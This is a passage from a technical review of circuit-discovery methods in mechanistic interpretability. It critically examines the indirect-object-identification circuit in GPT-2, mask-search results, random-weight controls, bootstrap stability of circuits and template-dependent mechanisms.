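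Neurons show a similar contrast. In Nanda's main network, a single frequency explained at least 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons. McCracken and colleagues trained 500 networks for each architecture and width, and found that a single wave described the neurons better in wider networks. But it is pointless to check whether neuron 44 handles frequency 14 in another network, because the numbering is arbitrary. Swapping any two neurons along with their weights doesn't change the network's output.

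Even the form of a typical neuron is disputed. Nanda and colleagues fitted products of waves in a and b, whereas McCracken and colleagues found that sums of waves fit the first layer best. Part of this disagreement may arise because Nanda and colleagues measured the neurons' outputs and McCracken and colleagues measured their inputs. A neuron's nonlinearity can turn sums into something closer to products.

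### Many networks, or one

The shares in the table describe populations of trained networks. A posterior over explanations of one fixed network is a different distribution, and either can be wide while the other is narrow.

If the 10% figure for MLPs also held for transformers with p = 113, a transformer not yet trained would have about a 10% chance of using frequency 14. The probability that Nanda's main network uses it is close to 1, because removing that frequency clearly hurt its performance. Variation between seeds is no reason to doubt this result.

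The population can still supply a prior for a network that nobody has examined. If an ablation test is positive for 99% of the networks that use a frequency and 1% of those that don't, a positive result raises the probability that the network uses that frequency from 0.10 to 0.92. With a prior of 0.5, the probability would rise to 0.99, so knowing how common a mechanism is before testing for it is useful.

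The standard transformer that Zhong and colleagues published is the opposite case. Its weights are fixed and public, and anyone can run it on every input, yet one paper describes it as a Clock and another finds the disc of the Pizza algorithm inside it. Training more networks would not settle which description is better. Further experiments on this network could help, because the two accounts make different predictions, unlike the tied explanations of the XOR network. Researchers would first have to agree whether an algorithm's name refers to the first layer or to the outputs.

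Agreement between seeds can also mislead here. If a measurement cannot distinguish two accounts in one network, repeating it in 703 networks shows that the result is reproducible but does not help us choose between the accounts.

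## Indirect object identification in GPT-2: one circuit, then many

Unlike with modular addition, researchers studying an ordinary language task such as indirect object identification (IOI) can't know the right algorithm in advance or check every input. In an IOI sentence that mentions Mary and John and ends with "John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, wrote 15 templates for such sentences and filled them with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

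### Twenty-six attention heads

The task can be solved with a simple procedure of finding all the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-2 does this with three main groups of attention heads. Duplicate token heads at the second "John" attend to the first one and signal that the name is a repeat. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) pass this signal to the end of the sentence and make later heads attend less to "John". Name mover heads then copy the name they attend to, now usually "Mary", into the output.

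The circuit also has induction heads and previous token heads, which together give GPT-2 a second way to detect the repeated name. Two more heads, the negative name movers, lower the score of the name they attend to. Counting eight backup heads, the circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. These are 18% of the model's 144 heads, but the circuit uses only 1.1% of the pairs of a head and a token position.

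Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output. In a technique they call path patching, they replaced one head's output with its value on a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along chosen paths to later components. Replacing the name movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer and head, both counted from zero), lowered the logit difference most.

Wang and colleagues then checked what the name movers do. These heads gave "Mary" (or the equivalent name) an average attention weight of 0.59. When the researchers passed a name through the output weights of one of these heads, the same name was among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. These results are evidence about what the heads compute, which a faithfulness score can't provide.

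The explanation also led to a successful prediction. If GPT-2 relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the share was only 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such simple examples without knowing the circuit.

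### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues expected GPT-2 to fail at the task when they ablated all three name movers, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over the copying, and they named the eight with the largest effect backup name movers. Four of these already behaved much like name movers before the ablation. The other four were more varied; two, for example, attended equally to both names and copied both. Wang and colleagues guess that the backups come from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so trains it to work when parts are missing.

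Some of the compensation needs no spare copy of the mechanism. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied the negative name mover 10.7 on ordinary text. This head attends to earlier words that the model is about to repeat and lowers their scores. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", and the head lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. This account explains 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's output.

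In the IOI task, the name movers predict "Mary", so head 10.7 lowers the score for "Mary". When a researcher ablates the name movers, head 10.7 has much less to suppress, which restores some of the lost score. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of this compensation to the two negative heads.

Such compensation makes ablation hard to interpret. A small effect can mean that a component does little, or that other components take over its job once it is removed. Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that runs two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, and gives the right answer if either one does. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful but incomplete, because it leaves out C₂.

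They therefore propose a further criterion, completeness. Let F be the average logit difference, M the full model, C the circuit and K any set of components in the circuit. The gap

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every K. C₁ fails when K is the whole of C₁, because nothing is left of the circuit while the model still works through C₂.

The 26-head circuit did well when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. But a greedy search found sets with a gap of up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original 3.56, so the circuit is incomplete by its discoverers' own standard. The discoverers also tried a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads. It matched the model's performance about as well as the full circuit did, so faithfulness is no reason to include the backups.

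### Statistical tests of published circuits

By 2024, researchers had published circuits for several tasks. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six of them against three strict standards:

- *Equivalence.* The circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other on about half of the prompts (between 40% and 60%).
- *Independence.* Once the circuit is gone, the scores of the remaining network should be unrelated to those of the full model.
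- *Minimality.* Removing an edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

Two circuits that came from compiled programs, where the right answer is known, passed all three. The IOI circuit failed all three.

Failing the equivalence test is not very damaging, because a circuit that recovers 87% of the logit difference will probably score below the model on most prompts even when it picks the right name. The minimality result is more useful. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges, and about half the edges of a circuit that compares years, with little effect on faithfulness.

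Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits with random ones and found that the IOI circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The IOI circuit is therefore clearly not an arbitrary piece of the network, but random circuits are a weak baseline. None of these tests shows whether a deliberate search could find a quite different circuit that does equally well.

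### Two circuits with 96 edges in common

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) carried out such a search. Their method gives every edge e an adjustable number lₑ and trains these numbers while the model's weights stay fixed. Training ends with a mask, a list of which edges are on and which are off. Edges that are off carry zeros, so the circuit has to work entirely by itself. The training minimises

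L = L_fidelity + λₛ L_sparsity + λ_c L_completeness + λₒ L_overlap

where the λs set the weight of each term. The fidelity term rewards right answers from the circuit, the sparsity term penalises extra edges, and the completeness term penalises a circuit if the rest of the network can still do the task. The overlap term is new:

L_overlap = (1/|E|) Σ σ(lₑ), summed over the edges e in R

Here R is the set of edges that earlier runs selected, |E| is the number of edges in the model, and σ(lₑ), between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the current run favours edge e. Reusing an edge from an earlier run is therefore penalised.

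The search produced two circuits, A with 1,158 edges and B with 1,289. Both produced the right name on every prompt. They share 96 edges, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.041. On eight other test sets, pairs of accurate circuits had indices between 0.05 and 0.11. Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 contains several distinct mechanisms for the same task, that each can support the task independently, and that all are active in normal operation.

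They describe the overlap of A and B as close to what chance would give. With 32,491 edges in the graph, two random sets of these sizes would share

1,158 × 1,289 / 32,491 ≈ 46 edges

with a standard deviation of about 6.5. The circuits share twice as many, even though the search penalised sharing. Random sets are a crude baseline, because useful edges have to join up into paths from input to output, and that alone creates some overlap. Still, 96 is too far from 46 to support the description.

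The index of 0.041 also shows how far apart the penalty can push two circuits, which usually overlap more than this. Without the penalty, the circuits from two runs with different random seeds had an index of 0.185, so they shared about 31% of their edges. In a separate series of 20 runs with the penalty, the first two circuits had an index of 0.13.

Counting nodes instead of edges raises the index for A and B to 0.64, but the circuits touch 68% and 73% of the nodes, so two independent choices of that size would give about 0.54. Node overlap still matters for how researchers test circuits, since some keep every edge that leaves a selected node. Makou and colleagues found that this raised the accuracy of their circuits by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

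The strongest evidence against two independent mechanisms is that removing A lowers the model's accuracy to 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. Removing B similarly lowers it to 45.8%. Without A, the network still contains 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges and nearly everything else, so if B could do the task independently, the model should still work, as in Wang and colleagues' example of C₁ and C₂.

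One explanation is that both circuits need the 96 shared edges, in which case they are not independent. Another is that B works only when the mask turns off the rest of the network, in which case its success in isolation is weak evidence about normal operation. The completeness term also biases the search against finding parallel mechanisms. If GPT-2 had two, removing one would leave the other working, and the search would penalise that.

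### Twenty runs and eleven common edges

Chen and colleagues repeated the search 20 times with the overlap penalty. The circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy, and only 11 edges appeared in all of them. Without the penalty, 20 edges appeared in every circuit. The result was similar on another model, Pythia-160M, where all 20 circuits shared 39 edges, although their average accuracy was only about 80%.

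The small number of common edges is weaker evidence against a shared core than Chen and colleagues take it to be, because the intersection of many sets shrinks quickly even when the sets have a lot in common. An edge that each run independently selects with probability 0.9 has only a 12% chance of appearing in all 20 runs. Reporting how often each edge is selected would be much more informative than reporting the intersection.

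Eleven shared edges is also far more than chance would produce. If each run had drawn its edges at random, the expected number common to all 20 circuits would be about 10⁻²⁶. The 20 circuits would together have used about 14,300 different edges, but they actually used 7,382. Each edge that was used appeared in 2.5 circuits on average, compared with an expected 1.3 for random draws.

Chen and colleagues report that the core of 11 common edges has an accuracy above 90% by itself, while the rest of the network performs near chance without it. In an appendix, they suggest that such shared edges could be "highly robust or essentially indispensable components", which is hard to reconcile with the paper's main claim. Makou and colleagues found a similar core for copying, where circuits that looked different shared edges that recovered nearly all of their performance.

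### The subset-sum argument

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. They assume that each edge adds a fixed amount to the model's logits on a given prompt, so the effect of a circuit is the sum of its edges' contributions. For N prompts with m logits each, this sum is a list of D = N × m numbers. If a circuit has s edges and no edge moves a logit by more than B, each number lies between −sB and sB. Dividing this range into steps of width δ sorts all possible lists into at most

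(⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

cells. If there are more circuits than cells, at least two circuits must fall into the same cell, so their logits differ by no more than δ, apart from the error in the approximation. Only a limited number of circuits can overlap heavily with any given one. If a cell contains more than that number, it must also contain two circuits with little overlap.

A graph of 32,491 edges has about 10^1,937 circuits with 1,000 edges. If a single edge can move a logit by δ, each of the D numbers has 2,001 steps, which gives 2,001^D cells. The circuits outnumber the cells only when D is below about 590. Two logits on fewer than 300 prompts fall within this limit, but matching the scores of the whole vocabulary would exceed it on a single prompt.

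A more basic gap is that two circuits in the same cell give similar answers but could both be wrong. To conclude that they also agree with the full model, Chen and colleagues assume that pruning changes each logit by less than half the gap between the model's top answer and the next best. For circuits that discard 97% of the edges, this assumes most of what the argument needs to show. It is also doubtful that the edges' effects simply add up after such a large change. The argument makes it plausible that many circuits behave alike on a small set of prompts, but it does not establish that GPT-2 runs several mechanisms.

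### Three edges through head 10.7

Starting from the 11-edge core, Chen and colleagues looked for the smallest part that could still do the task. They found a path of three edges that is right 86.7% of the time by itself:

input → MLP 0 → values of head 10.7 → output

This is surprising because head 10.7 is a negative name mover. In the intact model it lowers the score of the correct name, and patching it out raises the logit difference.

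The wiring suggests an explanation. An attention head weights each earlier token by comparing queries with keys, then combines the tokens' values using those weights. The three-edge circuit supplies only the values. The queries and keys receive zeros at every position, so the head should give every token the same weight. McDougall and colleagues had already examined the path from MLP 0 through this head's values to the output, and found that for 84.7% of the words in GPT-2's vocabulary, attending to a word puts it among the ten whose scores fall most.

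When the head attends equally to every token, it lowers the score of "John" twice, because the name occurs twice, and the score of "Mary" only once, so "Mary" ends up with the higher score. If this explanation is right, the three-edge circuit solves the task by counting names. The intact model doesn't use the head this way, because there the head attends mostly to the name the model is about to predict.

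Chen and colleagues also removed the three edges from the otherwise complete model:

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

They correctly conclude from the second row that no single edge is indispensable. Because the edges form a chain, removing any one of them cuts the whole path, so the row also shows that GPT-2 can do the task almost perfectly without this path.

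The third row is harder to explain. Once the edge from head 10.7 to the output is removed, the edge into the head's values can matter only through later components that read from the head. McDougall and colleagues found that, on ordinary text, most of this head's effect on the model's loss comes through its direct path to the output. Yet removing the second edge lowers the accuracy from 99.8% to 31.6%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Such a large and odd effect should be replicated independently before anyone builds on it.

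The circuits from the search depend on the three edges much more than GPT-2 does. Removing the edges from these circuits lowered their average accuracy to 52.3%. When Chen and colleagues banned the edges from the start, the search found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the full task.

Chen and colleagues then split the task by template. In one template the right answer is the first name ("Mary and John ... John gave a drink to"), and in the other it is the second ("John and Mary ... John gave a drink to"). When run on each template separately, the search found accurate circuits that contained none of the three edges and less than 3.5% of the total. The researchers conclude that the three edges seem essential only because IOI combines two tasks.

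But splitting the task also makes it easier. A circuit can get every prompt of the first template right by always outputting the first name, without detecting which name is repeated. Always outputting the second name works the same way for the second template. Either shortcut would score 50% on the mixed task. Testing each circuit on the other template would show whether it uses such a shortcut.

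### Whether the search finds a mechanism or makes one

The three-edge circuit illustrates a general objection to mask searches. Searching over which of 32,491 edges to switch on or off is a form of training, and it favors any combination that gives right answers, whether or not the model normally computes them that way. The search may therefore assemble a working subgraph from the model's parts rather than find one the model already uses.

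If so, stricter requirements should leave fewer acceptable masks and bring the circuits closer together. Chen and colleagues provide some evidence of this from another mask-search method, Edge Pruning, which replaces missing inputs with values from corrupted prompts or averages instead of zeros. They ran it with two different targets on the IOI task:

| Target | Lowest Jaccard index between two circuits | Edges common to all circuits | Average number of edges | Accuracy |
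|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the right name | 0.064 | 35 | 320 | 98.7% |
| Match the model's full output distribution | 0.340 | 226 | 499 | 97.0% |

The least similar pair of circuits shared about 12% of their edges when the circuits only had to choose the right name, and about half when they had to reproduce the probabilities of all possible next words. The latter circuits are larger, but their size explains very little of the increase, since chance alone would give an index below 0.01 in both cases. The lowest index also rose when the task was completing Python docstrings, from 0.109 to 0.344.

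Chen and colleagues suggest instead that the circuits agree more closely because matching the full distribution forces the search to keep edges that serve the model's output in general, such as those that make the next word grammatical. On this view, the agreement only looks like stability. Both explanations could be partly true. Comparing circuits for unrelated tasks, such as IOI and docstrings, would help to separate them, because if the extra shared edges are general-purpose, they should appear in both.

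The type of ablation also seems to matter. Chen and colleagues reran ACDC, which prunes edges one at a time, with the heads of each layer in different orders. When they replaced the values of removed edges with values from corrupted prompts, about half of an average circuit's edges appeared in every run, compared with 14% when they used zeros. Zeros put the model in unusual states, where a search may find combinations of edges that never operate in the intact model.

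### Random networks as a control

A more direct check is to run the same search on a network that cannot have the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond, because it did not correct for the large number of comparisons. The paper argues that interpretability needs a similar test, in which researchers apply their method to copies of the network with random weights.

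Let T be the score of the explanation for the trained network, such as a circuit's accuracy, and let T₁ to T_B be the scores that the same method achieves on B random networks. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least T) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048, so even a small number can be informative.

*The Dead Salmons* demonstrates the test on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, predicted whether a film review was positive better than guessing did. But none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT, so the comparison with guessing had made the result look much stronger than it was. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers passed the test.

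The equivalent test for A and B would be to run the mask search on randomised copies of GPT-2, with the same limit on edges, and score the circuits on names not used in the search. If the search also found thousand-edge circuits with nearly 100% accuracy in these copies, the accuracy of A and B would be no evidence about how GPT-2 does the task. Another control would be to keep GPT-2's trained weights but train the mask to produce a wrong answer, such as the repeated name. If that worked, it would show that the search can produce behaviour that the model doesn't have.

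Neither control can show that the trained model uses a circuit. The three-edge circuit would probably pass the random-weights test, because it relies on how head 10.7 learned to suppress words, but it lacks the head's normal attention pattern. Researchers would also have to check that the components behave the same way in the full model as in the isolated circuit.

It is equally important to know whether the tests can detect two separate mechanisms when they exist. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy an answer from the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a memorised answer, depending on a cue. In six models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. Makou and colleagues then extracted circuits that differed both in structure and in what they could do. Low edge overlap is much stronger evidence of separate mechanisms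 when functional tests also distinguish the circuits.

### Redundancy and uncertainty

Suppose that two groups of heads, P and Q, might each copy the right name to the output. There are at least four accounts of how the model works, and they predict different results when a researcher removes one group or both:

| Account | Without P | Without Q | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only P does the task | Fails | Works | Fails |
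| Only Q does the task | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Both do it, and either is enough | Works | Works | Fails |
| The task needs both | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Only one of the four accounts can be true of a given model and task, so it makes sense to give them probabilities that add up to 1. But P and Q can both be involved in the task. If the model still works when either P or Q is removed, but fails when both are removed, the third account gets nearly all the probability, and P and Q each have an inclusion probability close to 1. The researcher should then report that both groups do the task and that either is enough. Giving each group a probability of 0.5 would wrongly suggest that one of them does nothing.

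A search for small circuits can produce this mistake. The sparsity penalty discourages including both groups, so each run keeps only one. If half of the runs keep P and the other half keep Q, each has an inclusion frequency of 0.5, and a measure of jointness would classify them as substitutes. Two rival hypotheses with equal support would give the same figures. Repeating the search would not distinguish redundancy from uncertainty here, so interventions on the full model are needed.

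*The Dead Salmons* makes a related distinction between underspecification, where many explanations fit the same observations, and overdetermination, where several causes in the network are each sufficient. It recommends restricting the set of allowed explanations in the first case and making richer interventions in the second. If the causes are redundant, restricting the set can exclude the correct explanation, as a preference for small circuits did in the network with two copies of its input.

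The evidence on name copying in GPT-2 mostly fits the third account. The model works without the name movers, and a circuit without the backup heads works too. Most of the backups' contribution appears only after the name movers are removed, so they are not quite a second mechanism running alongside the first. Circuits A and B fit the fourth account better, since removing either one makes the model fail.

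A report on this step could therefore describe both the redundancy in the model and the uncertainty about a particular head's role. It could state that the name movers normally copy the name, that other heads largely replace them after an ablation, and that a particular head has a probability of, say, 0.8 of being one of the replacements.

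## Circuits found again on resampled data

A figure such as 0.8 for one attention head has to come from a Bayesian calculation or from repeated analyses, and repeating the analysis is much easier. In their 2026 paper, Méloux and colleagues repeated circuit searches for several models and tasks. They treat a circuit search as a statistical estimate from a sample of prompts, and they measure how much the result varies with the sample and the settings.

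### What a circuit search estimates

For a single pair of prompts, the score of an edge e is

S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, with e's value taken from x′) − Y(x)

where x is the clean prompt, x′ the corrupted one and Y the metric, such as a logit difference. Two runs of the model give this number exactly. A claim about a task needs something more general, which is the average over all the prompt pairs that count as the task:

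μₑ = E[S(e, x, x′)], for pairs (x, x′) drawn from a distribution D

This average is the estimand, the quantity researchers want to estimate. They use a sample because nobody can run every pair in D. The estimand depends on both the model and D, so it changes if another researcher writes different templates or corrupts the prompts differently.

Méloux and colleagues computed exact edge scores for GPT-2 small on two tasks, IOI and Greater-Than (in which the model completes a phrase like "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year). The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP, the gradient approximation, it often exceeded the mean. The spread in the exact scores is not an error in the method, since a model may use an edge more on some prompts than on others. The extra spread under EAP is approximation error.

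### How a cutoff amplifies noise

Suppose a researcher scores each edge on 100 prompts and keeps every edge whose sample average exceeds 0.95. One edge has a true average of 1.00. If the standard deviation of its scores across prompts is 0.5, the standard error of the average is 0.5/√100 = 0.05. The true average is one standard error above the cutoff, so the edge gets into the circuit with probability Φ(1) = 0.84. If the standard deviation is 1.2, the standard error is 0.12 and the probability falls to Φ(0.42) = 0.66. An edge with a true average of 0.90, which should stay out, gets in with probability 0.16 when the standard deviation is 0.5 and 0.34 when it is 1.2.

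If ten edges are far above the cutoff, ten average 1.00 and ten average 0.90, a circuit will contain about 20 edges with either standard deviation. Two circuits found on separate samples will share about 17.3 edges with the smaller standard deviation and 15.5 with the larger, which gives Jaccard indices of roughly 0.76 and 0.63. The circuits differ this much even though the model is the same and the ten edges far above the cutoff, about half of each circuit, appear in both.

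More prompts would help. To keep the first edge with probability 0.99, the researcher needs about 540 prompts with the smaller standard deviation and 3,100 with the larger. EAP would still take far less computation than exact scoring, since it needs three passes for each prompt pair, while exact scores for GPT-2 small need about 65,000 runs. But extra prompts reduce only the random part of the error. If EAP consistently underestimates an edge's score, the average will remain too low however many prompts the researcher adds.

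The bootstrap is also limited because it resamples the prompts already collected. Its inclusion frequencies therefore depend on that sample's average, which the researcher can't compare with the true average. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the edge in the example would get a frequency of about 0.98 if the 100 prompts averaged 1.05, and 0.5 if they averaged 0.95.

### A hundred resamples

Méloux and colleagues used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They studied IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement (SVA), which tests whether the model prefers the singular or plural verb that matches the noun. They reran EAP-IG on each of 100 bootstrap datasets, and also repeated the search on newly generated prompts and on paraphrases. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

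| What varied | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resamples | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Newly generated prompts | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrases | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Méloux and colleagues infer that the general mechanism is somewhat more robust to changes of wording than the individual edges are to sampling noise. The table supports this only weakly. The paraphrase row leaves out SVA, and on the five combinations of model and task that all three rows cover, the mean indices are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. This wider gap is harder to believe, because a bootstrap resample imitates a fresh dataset of the same size, so fresh datasets should produce at least as much variation. The errors also differ greatly. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the error was 0.66 under the bootstrap and 0.15 with new prompts. The experiments probably differed in something other than the resampling, perhaps the number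 or type of prompts.

The separate bootstrap results are more informative than the average. Each cell gives the mean Jaccard index, with the circuit error in brackets.

| Model | Greater-Than | IOI | SVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | – | 0.67 (0.11) | 1.00 (0.08) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 (0.21) | 0.39 (0.66) | 0.66 (0.80) |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 (0.21) | 0.34 (0.69) | 0.69 (0.75) |

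Méloux and colleagues suggest a mean index of 0.8 over at least 100 resamples as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. Only one of their eight combinations, GPT-2 small on SVA, reaches it, with every run returning the same circuit.

Two of the Llama results show that stability and faithfulness are separate. The SVA circuits were fairly stable, but their outputs disagreed with the model's on at least three quarters of the prompts. The IOI circuits were unstable and also failed to reproduce the model, so their instability is weak evidence about circuits that work. They may also have been tiny, since the IOI circuits had 3 to 12 edges when Méloux and colleagues compared settings on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Replacing one edge in a seven-edge circuit lowers the index to 6/8 = 0.75, which fails the proposed test. A fixed threshold is therefore much stricter for small circuits, and a list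 of each edge's inclusion frequency would be more informative. Méloux and colleagues note that the index could hide a stable core.

They suggest that Bayesian methods for learning network structure could supply their proposed posterior over graphs. Bootstrap frequencies already approximate a posterior for one narrow claim, that an edge's average score μₑ exceeds a fixed cutoff. If the errors are roughly normal and the prior on μₑ is flat, the share of resamples in which the average exceeds the cutoff approximates the posterior probability that μₑ does. But this is a claim about a score, and whether the edge belongs to the mechanism depends on whether the score measures the right thing and on which rival explanations the researcher considered.

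### Changing the settings

Méloux and colleagues also kept the prompts fixed and varied the estimator, the averaging method and the type of ablation. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they compared the circuits from seven combinations of these settings with the most central circuit among them. The lowest Jaccard index for Greater-Than was 0.086, where circuits of 10 and 28 edges shared three edges. For IOI, the lowest was 0.071, where circuits of nine and six edges shared one.

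Other low figures are less worrying than they look. One Greater-Than circuit had an index of only 0.57, but all 16 of its edges were also in the 28-edge circuit, so the two analyses differed only in how many edges they included.

In their largest comparison, Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once for GPT-2 small on Greater-Than and collected 330 circuits. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges ever appeared, whereas random circuits of similar size would have included thousands. About half of the 464 were in at least 10% of the circuits, and only a handful were in more than 80%. The most frequent, from MLP 10 to the output, was in 91.5%. These results suggest that two researchers studying the same model and task would agree on the few hundred edges worth considering, and on several that almost certainly matter, but disagree about most of the rest. This is milder than the warning Méloux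 and colleagues give in the conference's plain-language summary, that two such researchers could easily reach completely different conclusions.

Some disagreement between settings reflects a real difference rather than error. In one experiment, Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the token embeddings and varied its strength from 0.01 to 5. The overlap between circuits was most erratic at around 0.2. Weak and strong noise define different distributions D, so the edges that carry the effect of a small disturbance may really differ from those that carry the effect of a large one.

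### A less noisy estimator

Since part of the noise comes from the approximation, a better approximation could reduce it. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose a method called CEAP, which replaces EAP-IG's score with a quantity called conductance. Both methods move the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in K small steps. If aₖ is the activation on an edge after k steps, and gₖ the gradient of the metric with respect to that activation, the scores are

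EAP-IG: (a_K − a₀) × (average of the gₖ)

CEAP: Σₖ gₖ (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

EAP-IG gives the gradient at every step the same weight. CEAP weights each gradient by how much the activation changes during that step, so a steep gradient counts for little if the activation barely changes.

In an invented example, edge A contributes y² to the metric and edge B contributes 0.8y², and on each edge the activation y rises from 0 to 1. Exact patching would give effects of 1 for A and 0.8 for B. Suppose B's activation rises steadily while A's starts slowly and then speeds up (y = t², where t is the fraction of the path covered). With many small steps, EAP-IG scores A at 0.67 and B at 0.80, which is the wrong order, while CEAP matches exact patching with scores of 1 and 0.8.

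Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always ranks such edges correctly when the metric is a sum of separate contributions, and that EAP-IG's score does not always do so. The theorem covers a simplified case, because later layers in a transformer mix the contributions.

They then compared the two methods on four models, from GPT-2 small to Pythia-2.8B, using the same three tasks as Méloux and colleagues. For each task they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and searched each template separately. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's and were about as faithful. Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the sounder ranking. That is plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish it. The theorem concerns the order of edges on a given prompt pair, not how scores vary between samples, and an estimator can produce very stable scores that are wrong.

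### When the average describes no prompt

Wu and colleagues searched each template separately because they found that templates use different circuits. They scored 1,000 prompts from one task individually and compared the resulting circuits. For SVA in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with substantial circuit overlap within each group and hardly any between them. Noise in the single-prompt scores can't explain the low overlap between groups, since it would have lowered the overlap within groups as well. Circuits also differed by template on IOI and Greater-Than, and in Pythia-160M.

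Averaging over such templates can mislead, as three hypothetical edges show:

| Edge | Score on template 1 | Score on template 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Q | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| R | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With a cutoff of 0.55, the circuit for template 1 is P and R, and the circuit for template 2 is Q and R. The same cutoff on the averages keeps only R, dropping each prompt's most important edge. Lowering it to 0.45 keeps all three edges, a combination neither template uses, and no other cutoff on the averages recovers either circuit.

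Resampling the pooled prompts would not reveal the problem. With enough prompts from both templates, the averages barely change between resamples, so R gets an inclusion frequency near 1 and P and Q get frequencies near 0. The researcher has to resample within each template and report the frequencies separately.

Wu and colleagues conclude more broadly that a circuit covering a whole task may be out of reach, because people can phrase the task in countless ways. The conference abstract of *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* calls finding one impossible, while the full paper says it may be challenging. The evidence fits the weaker wording better, because countless templates could still fall into a few groups, as the SVA templates did.

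The practical worry is reasonable either way. In one case, Wu and colleagues took a circuit found on one prompt, which should have encouraged plural verbs, and patched it on another prompt. This shifted the model towards singular verbs. They also tested whether sparse models, trained to have few non-zero weights, merge the circuits of different templates. The overlap between templates rose with sparsity, but so did the overlap between unrelated tasks, so the models may have just reused the same parts for more purposes.

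### Different edges, same behaviour

Low overlap is evidence only that the circuits differ in structure. Makou and colleagues tested what happens to a circuit's behaviour when its edges change. In their copying task, the prompt has five words followed by a target word, then ten distractors, then the same five words again, and the model should continue with the target. They kept this format and varied only how common the words were in the training data.

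For each frequency band and each of five Pythia models, Makou and colleagues generated three independent sets of prompts and ran ACDC on each. Circuits from the same band had a mean Jaccard index between 0.39 and 0.80, depending on the model, and the mean for circuits from different bands was only 0.01 to 0.03 lower. In the largest model, only about a quarter of the edges appeared in all three circuits from a band. These differences in edges had almost no effect on behaviour. When the researchers tested a circuit on prompts from another set in the same band, its accuracy was 99.0% to 101.7% of its accuracy on the set used to find it.

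Edges that appeared in only one band's circuits also improved accuracy on other bands. When added to the edges common to all the conditions, they raised accuracy on other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own. Only 1% to 2% of these single-band edges recurred in all three searches, compared with 57% to 82% of the common edges. Inclusion frequency therefore separated a stable core from interchangeable extras, provided that the rule for counting an edge as core was not too strict. In the largest model, the edges found in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, while those found in at least three recovered nearly all of it.

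A circuit can fail on some prompts because it is too small, even when the model uses the same mechanism on them. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were right on 92% of prompts with common words, but circuits found with common words were right on only 72% of prompts with rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to size, because the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the common-word circuits. The results on their second task, SVA, support this explanation, since the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger there and the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models.

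None of this contradicts Wu and colleagues, since Makou and colleagues never changed the template. Their results do mean that a claim of separate mechanisms for separate templates needs a test of transfer. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* runs such a test on 136 pairs of task variants, such as active and passive sentences, by testing the circuit for each variant on the other. In 86 pairs, transfer worked in only one direction. Some of these may be further cases of a small circuit inside a larger one, and the paper accepts that one mechanism may subsume the other. Structural overlap did not reliably predict transfer. The median overlap index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.45 for those that did not transfer at all.

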